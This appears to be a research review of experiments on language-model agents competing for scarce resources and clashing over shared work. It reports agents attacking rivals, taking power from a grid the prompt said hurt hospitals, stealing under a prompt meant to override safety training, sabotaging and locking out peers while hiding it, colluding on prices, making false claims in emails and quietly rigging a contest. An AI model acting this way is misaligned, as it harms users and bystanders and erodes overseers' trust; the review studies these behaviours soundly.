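These percentages rest on very few trials. The reported averages and standard deviations fit six trials for each model and prompt, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six. A model that attacks a third of the time would go six trials without attacking about 9 percent of the time. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked in only one of six trials, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time if the prompt's wording had no effect.

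The two agents could do nothing that would make both better off, so neither the attacks nor the gifts count as cooperation or a failure to cooperate. A gift of energy lengthened the recipient's life but shortened the giver's. These trials compared models only under shortage, so they don't show how much the shortage itself affected the agents' behavior. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes attacked in separate runs with renewable energy and up to 60 agents.

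Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models pick up from their training text. This interpretation fits poorly with another of their tests, in which they told agents to fetch a treasure beyond a lethal poison zone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed in half its trials, obeyed every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never killed, obeyed in only a third of trials. GPT-4o-mini also obeyed in a third, but it fetched the treasure in only half of trials when the path was safe, so the poison does not explain all of its failures.

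### When equal shares would save everyone

In Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment, four copies of one model each needed 12.5 units of power to survive 13 turns. Each copy started with 10, 15 or 30 units, and a shared battery held as much as one copy started with. Only agents that started with 10 units needed more, and all four could survive if each drew 2.5 units from the battery. An agent could also take 10 units at a time from a forbidden power grid. The prompt warned that this harmed humans by taking power from hospitals and homes.

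The table gives the average number of times the four agents used the grid in a run, for seven of the eleven models. Each average comes from ten runs.

| Model | Start with 30 units | Start with 15 | Start with 10 | Agents that survived after starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
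| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

Five of the eleven models used the grid significantly more in the poorest condition than in the richest, though one of them rose only from 0 to 0.9 uses per run. The first four models in the table used the grid heavily even when each agent had more than twice the power it needed. Most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's increase came between 30 and 15 units, where no agent needed extra power. Its agents seem to have reacted more to a lower power reading than to a threat to their survival.

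Poor arithmetic probably contributed to how much Gemini's agents took from the grid. On turn 5 of one run, a Gemini agent called its 16 units "dangerously low", although it needed only one unit per turn and at most nine turns remained. It was bad at planning as well as willing to harm people. In the condition with the fewest resources, the four agents together were 10 units short, but Gemini's agents took about 360 from the grid.

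The models that left the grid alone did not share well either. The reported power totals imply that every model's agents emptied the battery in the poorest condition. Its 10 units could have kept all four Claude 3.5 Haiku agents alive, but fewer than two survived on average, as would happen if two agents each drew the maximum of 5. Claude's agents followed the rule that protected humans but failed to cooperate with one another, while Gemini's agents all survived at humans' expense.

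The instructions may have discouraged a fair split. They made survival each agent's main goal and warned that talking used up precious power, although every turn used one unit whatever the agent did. Agents could give power to one another, but even GPT-4o-mini, which gave most often, averaged only 1.6 gifts a run in the poorest condition. Llama's agents sent about 22 messages and invitations a run, but a third of the agents still died.

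Mohammadi and Yavari then tried to change the agents' behaviour by adding text about feelings. After an agent used the grid, they told it in its next input that it felt guilty, and after it shared power, that it felt satisfied. In the poorest condition, this cut Gemini's grid use from 36.0 to 8.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 31.3 to 6.9. Describing the same feelings in the opening instructions reduced Gemini's use almost as much, to 8.5, but Qwen's only to 20.8. Adding a written memory of past guilt brought Qwen's down to 3.9, about one use per agent. Even then, the agents were using a harmful source they would not have needed if they had shared the battery equally.

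### A reserve that refills too slowly

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tried to find how scarce a renewable stock has to become before language models start to run it down, a question GovSim left open. In their simulation, four copies of a model each manage an electricity user with spare power by day and a shortfall at night. A shared reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and refills fastest when half full. After using their own stored power, the four users together need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve.

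The main experiment varied only how fast the reserve refilled. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. The agents were also told that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but they were not asked to protect it. They could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

The table shows the percentage by which the reserve fell below half its current capacity, averaged over 24 rounds. The last two columns are calculations for purely self-interested users at two discount factors.

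| Fastest refill per round, in kWh | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 | Self-interested, factor 0.90 | Self-interested, factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 24% | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| 9.17 | 39% | 46% | 58% | 58% | 0% |

All three models kept the reserve healthy until demand exceeded the fastest possible refill, and then drew it down. In the scarcest condition, the reserve ran almost dry in 29 of 30 runs. While the reserve was at full health, the agents could have prevented this by each cutting their nightly use by only about 0.46 kilowatt-hours out of 10.

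This is the clearest evidence that scarcity itself can change what AI agents do, because the instructions, demand and starting reserve stayed the same. It is less clear that the agents were selfish, because according to the calculations, self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would have preserved the reserve for their own later use. The models behaved more like users with a factor of about 0.90 and were worse off as a result. In the scarcest condition, at least 93 percent of the emergency power they had to use came in the second half of the run.

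Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could all produce this pattern. Draining the reserve may also have been reasonable, because the agents did not know how long the run would last. An agent that saw a one-in-ten chance of each round being the last would have a discount factor of at most 0.90, which could make draining the reserve its best choice.

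In the scarcest condition, longer reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46 to 10 percent but did not significantly change GPT's or Grok's. Gemini had the same goal in both cases, so much of its overuse probably came from poor planning.

The researchers also tested a reserve that refilled quickly but faced higher demand, with the same ratio of demand to refill as in the scarcest condition. The shortfall was even larger, at 63 to 72 percent, so the result does not require a slow refill.

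### Fewer jobs, and a different goal

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents, each running on a different small language model, used energy for every token they produced, with larger models using more per token. They earned energy by answering exam questions, which served as jobs. Agents that solved the same question split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy stopped working until another agent donated some.

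The researchers cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a round. They told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. They ran each combination five times, for 30 rounds each time.

| | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group's energy, 12 jobs | Group's energy, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations per run | 0 | 0 | about 13 | about 13 |
| Clashes over the same job per run | 12.8 | 17.2 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
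| Active rounds, Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Active rounds, Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

The goal had a much larger effect on donations than the number of jobs. Agents with the selfish goal gave nothing in either condition, while those with the group goal gave about equally often in both. Clashes became more common when jobs were scarce. They rose further, to about 21 a run, when Hansen and colleagues kept all 12 jobs but removed the stage in which agents recommended actions to one another. Part of that increase occurred because discussion had also used energy, so agents stayed active longer without it.

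Six jobs for five agents is a mild shortage, since each agent could still have its own job. Only the hard, well-paid jobs were scarce, with two per round instead of four. Under the group goal, two of the small models earned more per unit of energy when there were fewer jobs. They spent less energy on choosing jobs, attempted more hard ones, and solved a larger share of those. With only five runs, these differences could be due to chance.

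Poor planning can also make generosity counterproductive. With 12 jobs, all five agents earned less per unit of energy under the group goal than under the selfish one, and none earned as much as it spent. Small, efficient models kept donating energy to revive larger ones that soon ran out again. Counting donations would make these groups look highly cooperative, even though the donations helped drain the total they were meant to increase.

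In another set of runs, agents could spend 10 energy to make a job worthless to everyone. One agent did this four times, and the others never did. The others' restraint is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage used up an agent's turn and earned it nothing. Hansen and colleagues offered the option only in runs with 12 jobs, so we don't know how often agents would choose it in a shortage.

### Sellers with little stock

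The agents in these simulations were told to survive, gather energy or keep the lights on, or were given no goal. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined agents with a more ordinary task, running a vending-machine business at a profit. Usually four agents competed for the same customers over a simulated year. They bought stock from outside suppliers and could email one another and exchange money or goods.

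Li and colleagues classified 2,583 emails from 20 such years, using a language model as a judge and checks against the simulation's records. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate prices or divide the market, and 12.6 percent of the emails met this definition.

Senders with little stock wrote more of these emails, with an odds ratio of 1.58 (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this ratio would raise a rate of 12 percent to about 18 percent. The size of the association depends on who judges the emails.

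| Emails counted as misaligned | Odds ratio for low stock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge's labels | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Gemini judge's labels | 1.36 | 0.94 to 1.97 |
| GPT judge's labels | 1.31 | 0.90 to 1.92 |
| Only emails on which all three agree | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.70 |

The last three intervals include an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no link. But the link remained significant under a majority vote of the judges and when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself. The evidence suggests that low stock has an effect but does not establish it.

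"Low stock" here means the lowest quarter of stock levels within a run, so some levels count as low even if no seller is seriously short. A seller with money can also order more. Low stock was not randomly assigned, either. A seller that is running out has more reason to write about orders and deliveries, and most of the false claims in the emails were about past payments or transfers of goods.

False statements made up about 65 percent of the misaligned emails, but many of them may have been mistakes. Agents seldom checked their records immediately before making a claim, and the main judge found no explicit intent to deceive in the 131 cases where it could read a summary of the sender's reasoning. A summary can leave out such intent, so this does not show that the senders were honest.

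The misaligned emails include both failures to cooperate and collusion, in which sellers would help one another at their customers' expense. About a fifth of them concerned collusion, so an increase in misaligned emails does not necessarily mean that the agents cooperated less with one another.

Falling revenue had no detectable link with misaligned emails, but only 196 emails came from sellers with enough sales history to test this. A competitor's behaviour predicted misaligned emails better than stock did. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor was more likely to send one back (odds ratio 1.65), and this link held in all the researchers' checks.

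### Robots that starved with food left

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulates a town where a robot controlled by a language model is trapped with its owner and one other person. Each has 15 units of food, and no more will arrive. The two humans are also software, although the paper presents the experiment as a contest between humans and AI. The paper describes the humans in one place as following fixed rules and in another as controlled by GPT-4o. The experiment therefore shows how language models treat characters with human names, but not how people would respond to the robot.

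A character needs three units of food a day to stay healthy, so 15 units are enough for five days. The robots died much sooner. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model controlling the robot | Days survived | Food left at death | Ethical violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 12 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 12 | 0 |
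| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0 |

The robots starved because they did not eat the food they had. They could eat only one unit per meal, and a meal counted only if they stated it clearly. In a sample plan from Chen and colleagues, the robot schedules only one meal for itself that day and spends much of the remaining time monitoring food supplies and discussing strategy.

These runs undermine the conclusion that DeepSeek's models hoard food while OpenAI's show restraint. GPT-4o's robots died with about as much uneaten food as DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek-R1 committed more violations, but most were "spying", which included watching the owner for chances to get extra food, and no robot stole anything.

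Chen and colleagues then had the software feed starving characters automatically as long as they had food. No robot committed a violation under the normal prompt, not even DeepSeek-R1's. With a prompt designed to override the models' safety training, the number of violations rose to between 181 and 244. These figures reflect the effect of the prompt much more than the effect of hunger.

In a smaller test that came closer to real need, the robot started with no food, its owner with 10 units and the other person with 100, so there was plenty to share. Chen and colleagues examined only the robot's plan for the first day. Ten plans by DeepSeek-R1 contained 36 violations, including 17 thefts. Ten by o4-mini contained two thefts, and ten by DeepSeek-V3 contained no violations. Adding an instruction to behave ethically eliminated all the violations.

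The standard prompt described food as a zero-sum game, pointed out that one could rob or steal, and told the robot that avoiding death was always its top priority. Chen and colleagues conclude that extreme conditions make violations much more likely. But they ran no comparison in which everyone had plenty of food, so they cannot separate the effect of scarcity from that of a prompt that suggests theft.

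### How the experiments compare

In the bargaining theory, it matters a great deal whether a stock can support everyone. The AI agents' behaviour followed this only loosely.

| Experiment | Enough for everyone if shared? | Could the agents communicate? | What happened under scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami, two agents | no | yes | three of eight models attacked |
| Mohammadi and Yavari | yes | yes | agents emptied the battery, and some models used the grid more |
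| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | yes, with small cuts in use | no | all three models ran down the reserve |
| Hansen and colleagues | a job for each agent, but few well-paid ones | yes | more clashes, about as many donations |
| Li and colleagues | sellers could restock | yes | perhaps more misaligned emails |
| Chen and colleagues | for about five days | yes | robots starved with food left |

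Most models refrained from killing when only one agent could live much longer, but agents often failed to share when all of them could have survived. To test whether this failure comes from incompetence or selfishness, researchers could first ask a model to divide the stock for the whole group. If it found the right split but then took more than its share when playing as one of the agents, poor arithmetic would not explain the failure.

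Differences between models were often larger than the effect of scarcity. In Mohammadi and Yavari's poorest condition, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid 36 times per run and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used it, while scarcity changed no model's use by more than about 12 times per run. But a model's behavior in one experiment is a poor guide to its behavior in another. GPT-4o killed most often in Masumori and Ikegami's trials, but committed no violations as the robot in Chen and colleagues' experiment under the normal prompt.

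Communication helped when it was about the decision at hand. In Hansen and colleagues' simulation, every agent proposed a job for every other agent before anyone chose, which made clashes easy to avoid. Mohammadi and Yavari's agents could talk freely but had no procedure for agreeing on each agent's share of the battery. An operator could add such a procedure to its scheduling software by requiring agents to state how much they plan to use before any can draw on a shared budget.

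### What role-played survival can show

A language model that "dies" in one of these simulations loses nothing outside it, because its file is still on the server and can be run again. In Leibo's apple game, training rewarded the agents for each apple, so scarcity changed which behaviour brought the most reward, and the agents learned accordingly. The language models instead responded to a description of scarcity, using habits from earlier training on text that included many human stories about hunger and shipwreck. They did not learn from rewards in the simulations.

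Such experiments can show that a model will choose a harmful action without being told to do harm, and that small changes in wording can alter the choice. Deployed agents also act on written descriptions of their situation, so a message that an agent's computing budget is almost used up might prompt behaviour similar to what a low energy reading did here.

The simulations cannot show that a model values its own existence, or how often it would seize real chips. Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents no goal, but a model can easily infer the kind of story from text about energy, death and attacks. A model may also detect that a test is artificial and behave differently elsewhere. Hansen and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of how real AI systems should be designed, and note that describing software in terms of survival can make it seem alive.

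Most of the models are also old, small or cheap by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes that look like selfishness, such as planning one meal a day, but they might also be better at taking more than their share. An operator could study this without mentioning death by lowering the chip quotas of agents that do real work and counting how often they cancel one another's jobs.

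## Experiments on AI agents in conflict and in repeated games

AI agents can also clash over ordinary work, without any story about hunger or death in their instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such clashes among copies of the company's Claude models. Other researchers have had language models play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games for points. These studies examine how agents behave once their aims conflict, and which rules make them cooperate. None set out to compare a scarce resource with a plentiful one. Nearly all the results concern AI systems dealing with one another, though one study also includes people.

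### Three agents and one program

In Anthropic's main experiment on conflict, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same server program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

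Control of the program was a rival resource, because installing one agent's version displaced the others'. All the models tested soon took the other agents' changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage those agents. They stopped each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised what they were doing. Salib and Goldstein's suggestion that copies of a model amount to a single decision-maker applies only to copies with identical goals, and in this experiment one difference in the instructions was enough to make copies work against each other.

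Each run had one of four outcomes: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was still going on after four hours. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98 percent of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce.

That figure covers only how the conflicts ended, so it leaves out any harm the agents did earlier. Anthropic's count of truces includes some Mythos runs in which one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents apologised in writing, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly".

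Agents could reach truces once they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, even though the three tasks remained incompatible. Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals.

No people took part, but the agents did not always know that. A Mythos Preview agent considering cutting off the others' access noted that this could harm "real colleagues", and weighed that harm against the risk of an endless fight. One such note is weak evidence of how often an agent would use force against people.

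### Settling the dispute by a contest

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the best-performing version. Anthropic calls this a commitment device. Like Powell's coin toss, it settles an all-or-nothing dispute without the damage of a fight, but it works only if the losers accept the result. In the case Anthropic describes, the Go and TypeScript agents accepted it, although they apparently could still have resumed the fight.

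However, the contest was not neutral, because the Rust agent proposed an "objective, verifiable criterion" after working out that Rust would probably win. It also reminded itself not to look as if it was "metric shopping", which means choosing a measure for the result it would give.

A rival may accept some bias in a contest if the alternative is a fight. Suppose three equally strong agents compete for a prize worth 1, and a fight would waste 40 percent of it. Each can expect 0.2 from fighting and 0.33 from a fair contest. If the criteria give the Rust agent a 55 percent chance and the other two 22.5 percent each, all three still do better than they would by fighting. Once the Rust agent's chance is above 60 percent, the other two would rather fight, so it would have to hide how far the criteria favour it. If a fight would waste more of the prize, the other two would accept a more biased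 contest.

The contest ended the conflict, but two of the three users did not get the language they asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, argues that agents should not be able to decide among themselves whether they have completed a user's task. Agents that stop and ask a human avoid this problem, because the users can then choose the language.

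### A flooded queue and fixed prices

Another Anthropic experiment did involve a scarce resource. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth, the amount of data it can handle at once. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent may have had a good reason to send more requests. Suppose a system picks requests at random and three agents make 30 each. An agent that doubles its requests to 60 raises its share of the places from a third to a half. If the other two do the same, each agent's share returns to a third, and the system has twice as many requests to process as it did at the start. An operator could prevent this by limiting how often each agent may make requests, and the commentary recommends building such limits into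 the system instead of relying on the agents' restraint.

In a pricing experiment, three to eight agents with the same costs sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. In both cases, the sellers cooperated at their customers' expense.

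Communication did not help the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

### Why similar agents fail together

Anthropic notes that agents that run on the same model and have received similar text tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

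This likeness makes rare mistakes more dangerous. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10 percent chance of flooding a shared system, which fails if four or more do. The system fails about 1.3 percent of the time if the agents decide independently, but 10 percent of the time if they always make the same choice. On average, one agent floods the system in both cases.

In theory, similarity between agents could also help them cooperate, since copies that expect to make the same choice have a reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The players that defected together made the same choice but did not get this benefit. An agent that defects to exploit cooperative partners is making a mistake if its partners are reasoning in the same way.

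Agents that are alike have particular trouble taking turns. Ten copies of the same agent that find a system busy might all wait five seconds and then collide again. An operator could fix this by giving each copy a numbered slot or having each wait a random amount of time.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that a harmful idea could spread from agent to agent, or that something in a shared environment could affect many agents at once. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with AI systems from a different model family. Goldstein's proposal for a wide range of AI designs would reduce the same danger. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and presumably different makers. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

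### Forgiveness and taking turns

A single bad round can also end cooperation in a repeated game. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five older models play ten-round games against one another and against simple programmed strategies. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and its partner got nothing.

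In a ten-round game, OpenAI's GPT-4 faced an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection, which is how the grim trigger strategy works. It scored 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have scored by forgiving the opponent, but the two players' combined score was 100 instead of 154.

The researchers told GPT-4 how many rounds there would be, so constant defection was the equilibrium strategy. When they told it that its opponent would defect only once, it defected in every round. When they said instead that other players sometimes make mistakes, it resumed cooperating after a defection. That advice could be useful on a busy cluster, where a job that runs late by accident may look like a broken promise.

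GPT-4 was also bad at taking turns. In another game, the players got points only if they chose the same option, but each had a different favourite. A match gave 10 points to the player who preferred that option and 7 to the other. Against an opponent that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they matched only half the time. It averaged 5 points a round, but could have averaged 8.5 by alternating too.

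GPT-4 could predict the opponent's alternating moves from the fifth round onwards, but it used these predictions only when the researchers made it predict the next move before choosing its own. Agents that play like this would also struggle to share a resource by taking turns, which can work when there is too little to divide.

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, without telling them whether their partner was a person or a machine. When GPT-4 predicted each person's move before choosing its own, the two sides coordinated more often in the turn-taking game, and people scored more points. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also rose slightly, but people's scores did not change significantly. People were more likely to think this version of GPT-4 was human. Since people tend to cooperate less with partners they know to be machines, some of the extra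 cooperation may have come from this belief rather than from better play.

### Bidding for a shared resource

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents that bid for parts of a fixed resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. In their example with two agents, the whole resource was worth 2 to each. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, receives half the resource and gains 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, each still receives half but gains 0.9, while the owner's income falls from 1 to 0.2.

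Agents instructed to consider only the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents instructed to get the highest total over ten rounds bid low, but their prompt also included an explanation of why low bids would benefit everyone and advice to match a low bidder and punish a high one. The experiment shows that the agents could carry out a cooperative plan, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. When the prompt mentioned many rounds but didn't include this advice, agents changed their bids very slowly, and the result depended on their first moves.

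In a second game, two sellers could both earn more if both produced less. Each began at the equilibrium output of 5 units, earning 25 a round, and by the fifth round each had cut output to 3.75 and was earning about 28. When the researchers made one agent's opponent overproduce and then make amends, the agent retaliated for one round and then cooperated again. It was more forgiving than GPT-4 had been, but it raised its output near the end of the game and acted purely in its own interest in the last round.

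Cooperation also broke down abruptly when the two sellers differed greatly in how much they could gain from each unit. In larger groups, agents cooperated when they could see each other's individual actions, but behaved erratically when they could see only the total. An operator that publishes each agent's use of a cluster might therefore encourage restraint, though the same information would make it easier for agents to coordinate on low bids.

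### Reasoning models and public goods

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested cooperation with a 15-round public goods game. In each round, seven agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute. The software multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven were in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, while the group as a whole gained a net 0.6.

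Before contributing, each agent could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another, or a group without such sanctions. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the receiver one. A punishment cost the giver one token and took three from the receiver. Including the extra tokens for sanctions, each agent would get 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

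Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | ordinary | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
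| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The reasoning models contributed less. o1-mini often wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff, although the prompt had not told the agents to pursue any goal. People in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama did.

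The results for o3-mini complicate the conclusion that reasoning makes models less generous. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, although its payoff fell. At high effort, its contributions created about 7.5 extra tokens per agent in each round, but its payoff implies that punishments destroyed about 10.6, so the agents would have been better off if none had contributed or punished. This result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five.

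People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so if they work, they encourage contributions with less loss to the group than punishment. Rewards may be less effective with an agent that gains more by contributing nothing than the others are willing to give it.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models*, tested models in six economic games. Reasoning models cooperated less than other models and did less to enforce cooperation. Groups with more reasoning models earned less over repeated rounds.

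### Mechanisms that raised cooperation

*CoopEval* compares ways to make cooperation worthwhile for agents instructed to maximise their own points. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Results in the table are scaled so that 0 percent is the result if everyone defects and 100 percent is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn the most.

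| Mechanism | Average result | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record and its past partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
| New partner each round, with only the partner's record | 32% | not calculated |
| Same partner for many rounds | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator that acts for agents that delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contract with payments that depend on what each agent does | 80% | 100% |

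Without any mechanism, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and lost out to the others in the simulation.

Like the enforceable contracts that Salib and Goldstein describe, these contracts make cheating unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma used in these tests, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. When a contract requires a lone defector to give the other player 2 points, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

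The agents wrote the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves, then voted on which proposal to use. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. But the researchers' software enforced the chosen proposal, and agents of different companies could not count on such enforcement. Contracts also helped some weaker models less. They did not get GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to cooperate in a stag hunt, perhaps because the rules were too complicated for these models.

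The models cooperated with the same partner about equally often whether the chance of another round was 70, 80 or 90 percent. This is not very surprising, because with these payoffs grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever that chance is at least 50 percent. Lower chances would better test whether agents respond when a shortage threatens to end their relationship.

Records of past behaviour helped cooperation much less than theory suggests they could. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Adding information about earlier partners reduced cooperation further. An operator that publishes agents' records may therefore also have to teach the agents how to use them.

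### What assigned conflict says about ordinary use

The researchers in Anthropic's conflict experiment gave the agents tasks that could not all succeed and administrator rights over the machine they shared. The experiment can therefore show what agents may do in such a conflict, but not how often one will occur. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the design. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that Anthropic names no specific case, and that incompatible tasks and administrator rights rarely occur together in normal use. The experiment also used only Claude models.

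Administrator rights raise the payoff of a one-sided attack. An agent without them might still overwrite another's work, but it could not lock the other agent out and keep the program for itself. Security specialists in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. Two of the four specialists in the article run security companies and so have an interest in such advice, but the lower payoff of attacking without administrator rights also supports it.

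*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about everyday tasks. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings where agents acting for simulated users shared resources such as a compute budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and setting, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. These failures are milder than sabotage, but they occurred without researchers giving the agents contradictory orders.

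Naming a leader and clearly stating priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. Group food orders went better when agents could not order until they had read their messages. But in one of Anthropic's experiments, where groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game together, naming one agent chief executive made little difference. According to the commentary on those experiments, the title gave that agent no power to cancel work or control a budget. The task may also matter, since agents can settle a budget with one decision, while a large program requires many interdependent decisions.

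Agents can gain little from working together even when they share a goal and have no reason to fight. In another of Anthropic's tests, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents that worked separately found 21. The group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half the flaws it found were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not searched. In the parts that both searched, the group and the separate agents found about the same number of flaws per token.

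### Whether greater capability brings more cooperation

Newer Claude models ended conflicts sooner, and more often by agreement. But Anthropic concludes that being better at carrying out tasks does not necessarily make a model better at coordinating, since it can also use force more quickly. A Mythos agent that locks out its rivals within minutes could do serious damage, even if it later apologises.

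The game-building results can also mislead, because agents can get more changes accepted without getting better at working together. In groups of 80, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Staying apart is a reasonable way to avoid conflict when there is room for everyone, but it doesn't help when several agents need the same chip.

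More capable agents were better at pooling information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer, but facts known to individual members pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Newer models were also better at noticing which of several sources was lying. Both abilities could prevent conflicts caused by poor information, but they do not remove a reason to seize a resource.

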